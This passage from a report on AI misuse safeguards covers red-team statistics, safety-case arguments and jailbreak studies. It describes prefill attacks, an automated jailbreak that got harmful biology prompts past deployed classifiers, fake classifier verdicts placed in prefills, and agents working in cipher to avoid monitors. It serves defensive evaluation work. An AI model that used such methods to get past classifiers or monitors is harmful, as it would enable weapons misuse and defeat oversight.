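The same caution applies to Anthropic's red-team results, which include many queries but very few successes. The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes the events occur independently at a constant rate. The table applies this model to the high-risk vulnerabilities that testers found in the four systems Cunningham and colleagues compared.

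| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, including those of the first and final systems. Overlap doesn't prove that two rates are the same, so it helps to compare them directly. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in these two systems combined, and the final system received about 22% of the queries sent to the two. If both were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of finding one or none of the 14 in the final system. The final system may well be more robust, but the counts on their own are weak evidence for it.

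Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because red-team queries aren't independent trials. One tester may send thousands of versions of a single idea, which either all fail or lead to one success. Testers also learn from earlier attempts, and may stop once they have earned the reward. It would be more realistic to treat each tester as one unit and see how much the rate changes when different testers are left out. But no analysis can get much information out of a single success, so learning more requires more testing.

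### What a report must disclose

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report states:

- which system the tester attacked, with the model version, the classifiers and their settings, and the date;
- whether the interface really continued the prefills, and whether users can see the model's reasoning;
- which harmful requests the test used, how many there were, and who checked that they were harmful;
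- what kinds of prefill the test used, how many variants of each, and whether anyone tailored them to the model or the classifier;
- how many attempts each request got, with the sampling settings, and whether the attacker could learn from failures;
- the success rate without prefills for the same number of attempts, with the classifiers on and off;
- whether the headline rate is per attempt, for the best single strategy or for any strategy;
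- what text each classifier received, and how much of a blocked reply had already reached the user;
- which judge scored the replies, what it read, what score counted as a success, and whether it is related to the safeguard;
- the judge's precision and recall on a sample that people labelled, including some prefilled replies;
- the false positive rate at the threshold used in the attacks, with the size and source of the harmless set;
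- the raw counts behind every percentage, and an interval that allows for repeated attempts by the same tester or at the same request.

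## What evidence should come before relying on a classifier?

A company that wants to rely on a classifier has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable in its planned deployment. An attack success rate isn't enough to show this, because it doesn't measure how many people will attack, how long they will keep trying or how much harm one success could do. A safety case brings these facts together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and applies it to AI misuse.

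For a weak model, the developer can argue that nobody could do serious harm with it even if every safeguard failed (an inability case). If the model is capable enough to be dangerous, the argument has to rest on the safeguards (a control case).

Two government bodies have published guidance on what evidence to gather. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and plans are sufficient. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or review it. The list of safeguards should include whatever keeps them effective over time, so a developer with an excellent classifier but no plan for updating it would have an incomplete case.

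*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US federal standards agency NIST, recommends that developers establish that safeguards work before relying on them. It also recommends that they consider changing or delaying a release if they can't manage the risk adequately. The guidelines are voluntary, and the 2025 text is a second draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* opened it to comment until 15 March of that year.

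### From red-team hours to risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take to get past the safeguards.

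Let $E(r)$ be the extra time an attacker needs to get $r$ answers past the safeguards, and $Q$ the number of requests a novice would make per day without them. The model assumes that safeguards only delay the attacker:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q),$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the chances of success after $t$ days without and with safeguards. The expected annual harm is then

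$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage from one success, and $f(t)$ the distribution of how long novices keep trying. Subtracting the harm expected if nobody had deployed the model gives the uplift, the harm that the deployment adds.

Suppose novices start 20 projects a year. Anyone who gets answers to 100 questions has a 10% chance of success, and nobody succeeds with fewer. Without safeguards, a novice asks five questions a day and finishes in 20 days. The safeguards add 30 days, and finding the same information without the model takes 80 days altogether.

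| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Model with safeguards | 50 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 1.00 |

In this example, the model adds 0.96 successes a year without safeguards and 0.16 with them. Testers found that getting past the system takes 30 days, which is enough to make most novices give up.

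The persistence column is the weak point. Red-teaming can measure the 30 days, but the share of novices who would keep trying for 50 days comes from expert judgement. If that share were 20% instead of 10%, the guarded model would add 0.36 successes a year, more than twice the estimate at 10%. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more helpful than having no model.

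### A case for one hosted model

For example, a company might host a model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Customers use the model through a chat app, the company's API and a cloud reseller, and an exchange classifier protects it. The company claims that the deployment adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. To show that this holds under output-prefix attacks, the company needs at least five supporting claims.

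| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every access route rejects or inspects prefilled text | A list of all routes, including old API versions and resellers, with the result of prefilling half a harmless sentence on each | A route that continues the sentence without sending the prefill to the classifier |
| The classifier reads the text it needs | Live logs in which the request, the prefill, the continuation and any visible reasoning all reach the classifier | An exchange that the classifier blocks as a complete transcript but passes in the live system because part of the text is missing |
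| Adaptive tests cover output-prefix attacks | Separate results for skilled testers who could change the request, the prefill and earlier messages together | A universal jailbreak that took less effort than the risk estimate assumes |
| The company finds and repairs misses quickly | Measured times from the first successful use of a jailbreak to a repair that holds, from real cases and drills | A jailbreak that stayed usable for longer than the risk estimate allows |
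| The company repeats the tests when the model or classifier changes | A dated record that matches every live version to a test | A live version that nobody tested, or one that fails where the previous version passed |

The company should first check the claims about access routes and classifier inputs. It can check them almost completely with little effort, and if either is false, the red team may have tested a different system from the one attackers will use.

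Rejecting prefills takes less evidence to justify than inspecting them, because the developer only has to show that the server returns an error for prefills on every route. If the server accepts and inspects prefills, an attacker can write text that reaches both the model and the classifier, and can use it against either. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an attack of roughly this kind, which puts a fake classifier verdict in the prefill. Prefill inspection therefore needs its own adaptive tests.

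An engineer could check what the classifier reads by putting a different harmless code word in each part of a conversation and looking for all of them in the classifier's input. The check should run automatically with every software release, since an update to the chat template or the API could accidentally drop a field.

The claim about adaptive tests depends on who the testers are. Clymer and colleagues want contractors with no shares in the company, hired for their skill at evading safeguards and paid well for success. They also want participants from a public bounty programme. Testers may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them, as an attacker could. Banning their accounts would waste their time, so the system only tells them when it would have done so, and the developer adds the time needed to get a new account to their total time. The developer also avoids training the safeguards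 on the testers' prompts, except through the same patching that runs in deployment. Otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping these testers but not other attackers.

NIST recommends considering every level of access an attacker might have and finding the lowest one at which the red team succeeds. For prefill attacks, testers could start with only a chat window, then get control of earlier messages, then of the start of the reply. If they succeed only when they control the start of the reply, much of the protection depends on blocking prefill, and any route left unblocked by mistake would be a serious vulnerability. If they succeed from the chat window, the company has a more serious problem, because attackers don't need prefill at all.

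The time allowed for repairs should depend on how quickly an attacker could do harm. Clymer and colleagues allow one month, a figure they call arbitrary. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether, but the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices need time to complete their projects. A month is short enough in that case, but would be far too long if someone with a working jailbreak could cause large-scale harm within days.

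A patch also has to stop more than the exact prompt that led to it. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of a jailbreak, giving each to a different tester, and measuring how well patching works against all of them.

Zhu and colleagues' results show why a company that claims to have fixed a weakness should say which component it fixed. They ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack from AISI, against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. On the three guarded models, between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts got past the latest classifier. Anthropic has developed measures against this attack, but the test scored each exchange with the classifier alone, so it couldn't measure any protection from monitoring accounts or patterns across queries. A company could truthfully claim to have dealt with an attack that its classifier still misses. Its safety case would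 then depend on the monitoring, and would need evidence that the monitoring works.

A change to the model or the classifier is a clear reason to repeat the tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds outside events, such as the discovery of a new way to bypass safeguards. A more capable model needs a new assessment even if the classifier works as well as before, because the answers that get through may be more useful to an attacker.

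### Can a company count on jailbreaks making the model worse?

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers less accurate, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. A company might want to count this loss in its safety case, because it could tolerate more classifier misses if the attackers who got through received poor answers.

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether this holds for strong models. They collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, professional red teams and published research. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role-play and adversarial strings. They applied them to five sets of harmless biology and science questions, with five Claude models, and also tested the strongest, Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best score, as an attacker who wanted good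 answers might. The relative loss is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}.$$

Jailbreaking lowered accuracy across the benchmarks by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The table gives accuracy in percent, with jailbroken scores averaged over all the attacks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, jailbroken |
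|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning problems. On the other four benchmarks, its average relative loss was about 3.5%. On all five benchmarks, including cloning, the jailbroken model scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Despite the loss in performance, an attacker who jailbreaks a new model can still get better help than an honest user would get from an older one.

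Much of the improvement comes from decoding ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding correlated strongly with success at the task, and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

A safety case, however, should use the results for attacks that get past current classifiers rather than the average over all 28 attacks. Most of the 28 don't get past them, and an attacker will choose one that does. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced accuracy by less than 5% on each of the three guarded models, and by about 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Its prefix misleads the classifier but leaves the question in plain language, so the model can ignore the prefix and answer. Prefixes that fooled the classifier more thoroughly didn't make the answers any worse. A company therefore can't assume that making its classifier harder to evade will force attackers to accept worse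 answers.

Zhu and colleagues advise against assuming in a safety case that a jailbreak will meaningfully reduce a model's capability. A developer who wants to claim such a reduction should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

In their own preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on biology tasks, with tools and helper agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% for a simple letter-substitution cipher to 75.6% for an attack with many example dialogues. The agents instructed to work in cipher also kept slipping back into plain text, which a monitor could have caught. Jailbreaks may therefore still greatly reduce performance on long projects, but a better-adapted attack could make the loss smaller.

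The study covers one company's models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones. It has no separate figure for plain prefills. Attacks that added more text to the input generally reduced accuracy more, so a prefill of a few words might lower it very little. That would fit the small losses Struppek and colleagues found for the Qwen3-Next models. A prefill can reduce accuracy much more if it makes a model skip its reasoning, as it did with GPT-OSS.

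### How much evidence for which misuse?

For ordinary misuse, such as scam emails, a company can learn from its mistakes because many people attempt it, each success does limited harm, and reports from victims show which kinds of message the classifier misses. The classifier can be useful without stopping everyone, so a test on known attacks, a measured false positive rate and regular review of live traffic may be enough to start with.

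Developers can't wait for incidents to find out whether safeguards against biological weapons work, so nearly all the evidence has to exist before release. It should include adaptive tests by experts and a review by people outside the company. NIST recommends a margin between the estimated risk and the risk the developer will accept, with a larger margin when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. If the company in the earlier example had set its limit at 0.2 added successes a year, an estimate of 0.16 would be below it, but one wrong guess about novices' persistence would put the true figure at 0.36.

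A case can be difficult for reasons other than severity. Clymer and colleagues' method depends on the harmful project taking weeks and many requests. If two or three answers were enough to cause serious harm, the attacker might finish before anyone noticed the jailbreak, and fast repair would help little. Cyberattacks are also difficult because they can take so many forms that no set of test requests covers them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harmful tasks that are especially easy or look almost innocent, because if testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

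The evidence needed depends as much on the attacker's skill as on the harm. A bounty programme with capable participants is reasonable evidence about novices if the participants have at least as much time, money and information as the novices. It is much weaker evidence about an organised team, because outside experts found universal jailbreaks for Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system when the bounty's participants had found none. When a red team has fewer resources than the attackers it represents, NIST suggests compensating by giving it extra access or an easier task.

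Skill at biology is also different from skill at jailbreaking. A trained virologist may need fewer answers from the model and be able to spot the wrong ones, yet not know how to get past a classifier. A case that covers only novices needs a reason for leaving such people out, such as evidence that the model adds little to what they already know.

Money is also a poor way to separate novices from experts, because the queries for AISI's automated attack cost a tiny fraction of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. A novice lacks the skill to develop such an attack and a way to avoid being banned while running it.

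### Why the case fails for downloaded weights

Nearly every claim in the worked case depends on the company controlling the server, and it has no such control over downloaded copies. The claims about access routes and classifier inputs don't hold for those copies. The company also can't repair a copy on somebody else's computer, and a new release, however well tested, leaves the old one in circulation.

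In the uplift model, evading the classifier takes no time, and refusal training adds little time. A developer who wants to publish the weights of a capable model therefore needs a different argument.

Clymer and colleagues' case doesn't cover open weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two alternatives to relying on safeguards. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk, or society can prepare for the new capability, for example by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Such preparation lowers an attacker's chance of success or the damage from each success, whether or not the attacker runs a classifier. But it has to be in place in time, and the developer usually doesn't control it.

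A company that hosts someone else's open model can argue convincingly that its own service adds little risk, but its classifier does little to reduce the total risk from that model.

### Is it enough to raise attackers' costs?

Clymer and colleagues' model gives the best argument for running an imperfect classifier. A safeguard that every determined tester eventually beats can still prevent most attacks by novices, because few novices are that persistent. In the example above, 30 days of extra work removed five sixths of the harm that the language model added.

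The objection is that if somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the next attacker needs minutes instead of 30 days. This is the main reason Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue throughout deployment and want the developer to buy jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. They also have the developer retrain the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks.

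How much a shared jailbreak matters depends on how often one appears and how long it keeps working. Suppose that in the example each one removes the safeguards entirely for a month, for every novice. With one a year, the model adds an average of

$$\frac{11 \times 0.16 + 1 \times 0.96}{12} \approx 0.23$$

successes per year. With four a year, it adds about 0.43, and if some jailbreak is always in circulation, the full 0.96. Even four leaks a year would leave the harm at less than half of what it would be without safeguards. But the company that had promised to stay below 0.2 would have broken its promise after the first.

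This calculation could be too optimistic. It keeps the number of attempts fixed, as Clymer and colleagues' simulation does, but a public jailbreak might tempt people who would otherwise never have started. Their model also assumes that novices gain nothing from asking more than a certain number of questions per day. But someone who expects a jailbreak to stop working next week has good reason to ask all 100 questions today and save the answers. The saved answers wouldn't help with problems that only come up later in the laboratory, but they would make a repair after a month much less valuable than it looks.

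The two sides are partly answering different questions. A classifier is worth running if the harm it prevents outweighs its computing cost and the harmless requests it blocks, and even one that misses some attacks can meet that standard for a model already on the market. A company that uses the same classifier to justify releasing a more dangerous model has to show that the harm that still gets through is acceptable. To do so, it needs to know how quickly shared jailbreaks appear and how quickly it can close them, and a red-team exercise that ends on release day can't measure either rate.
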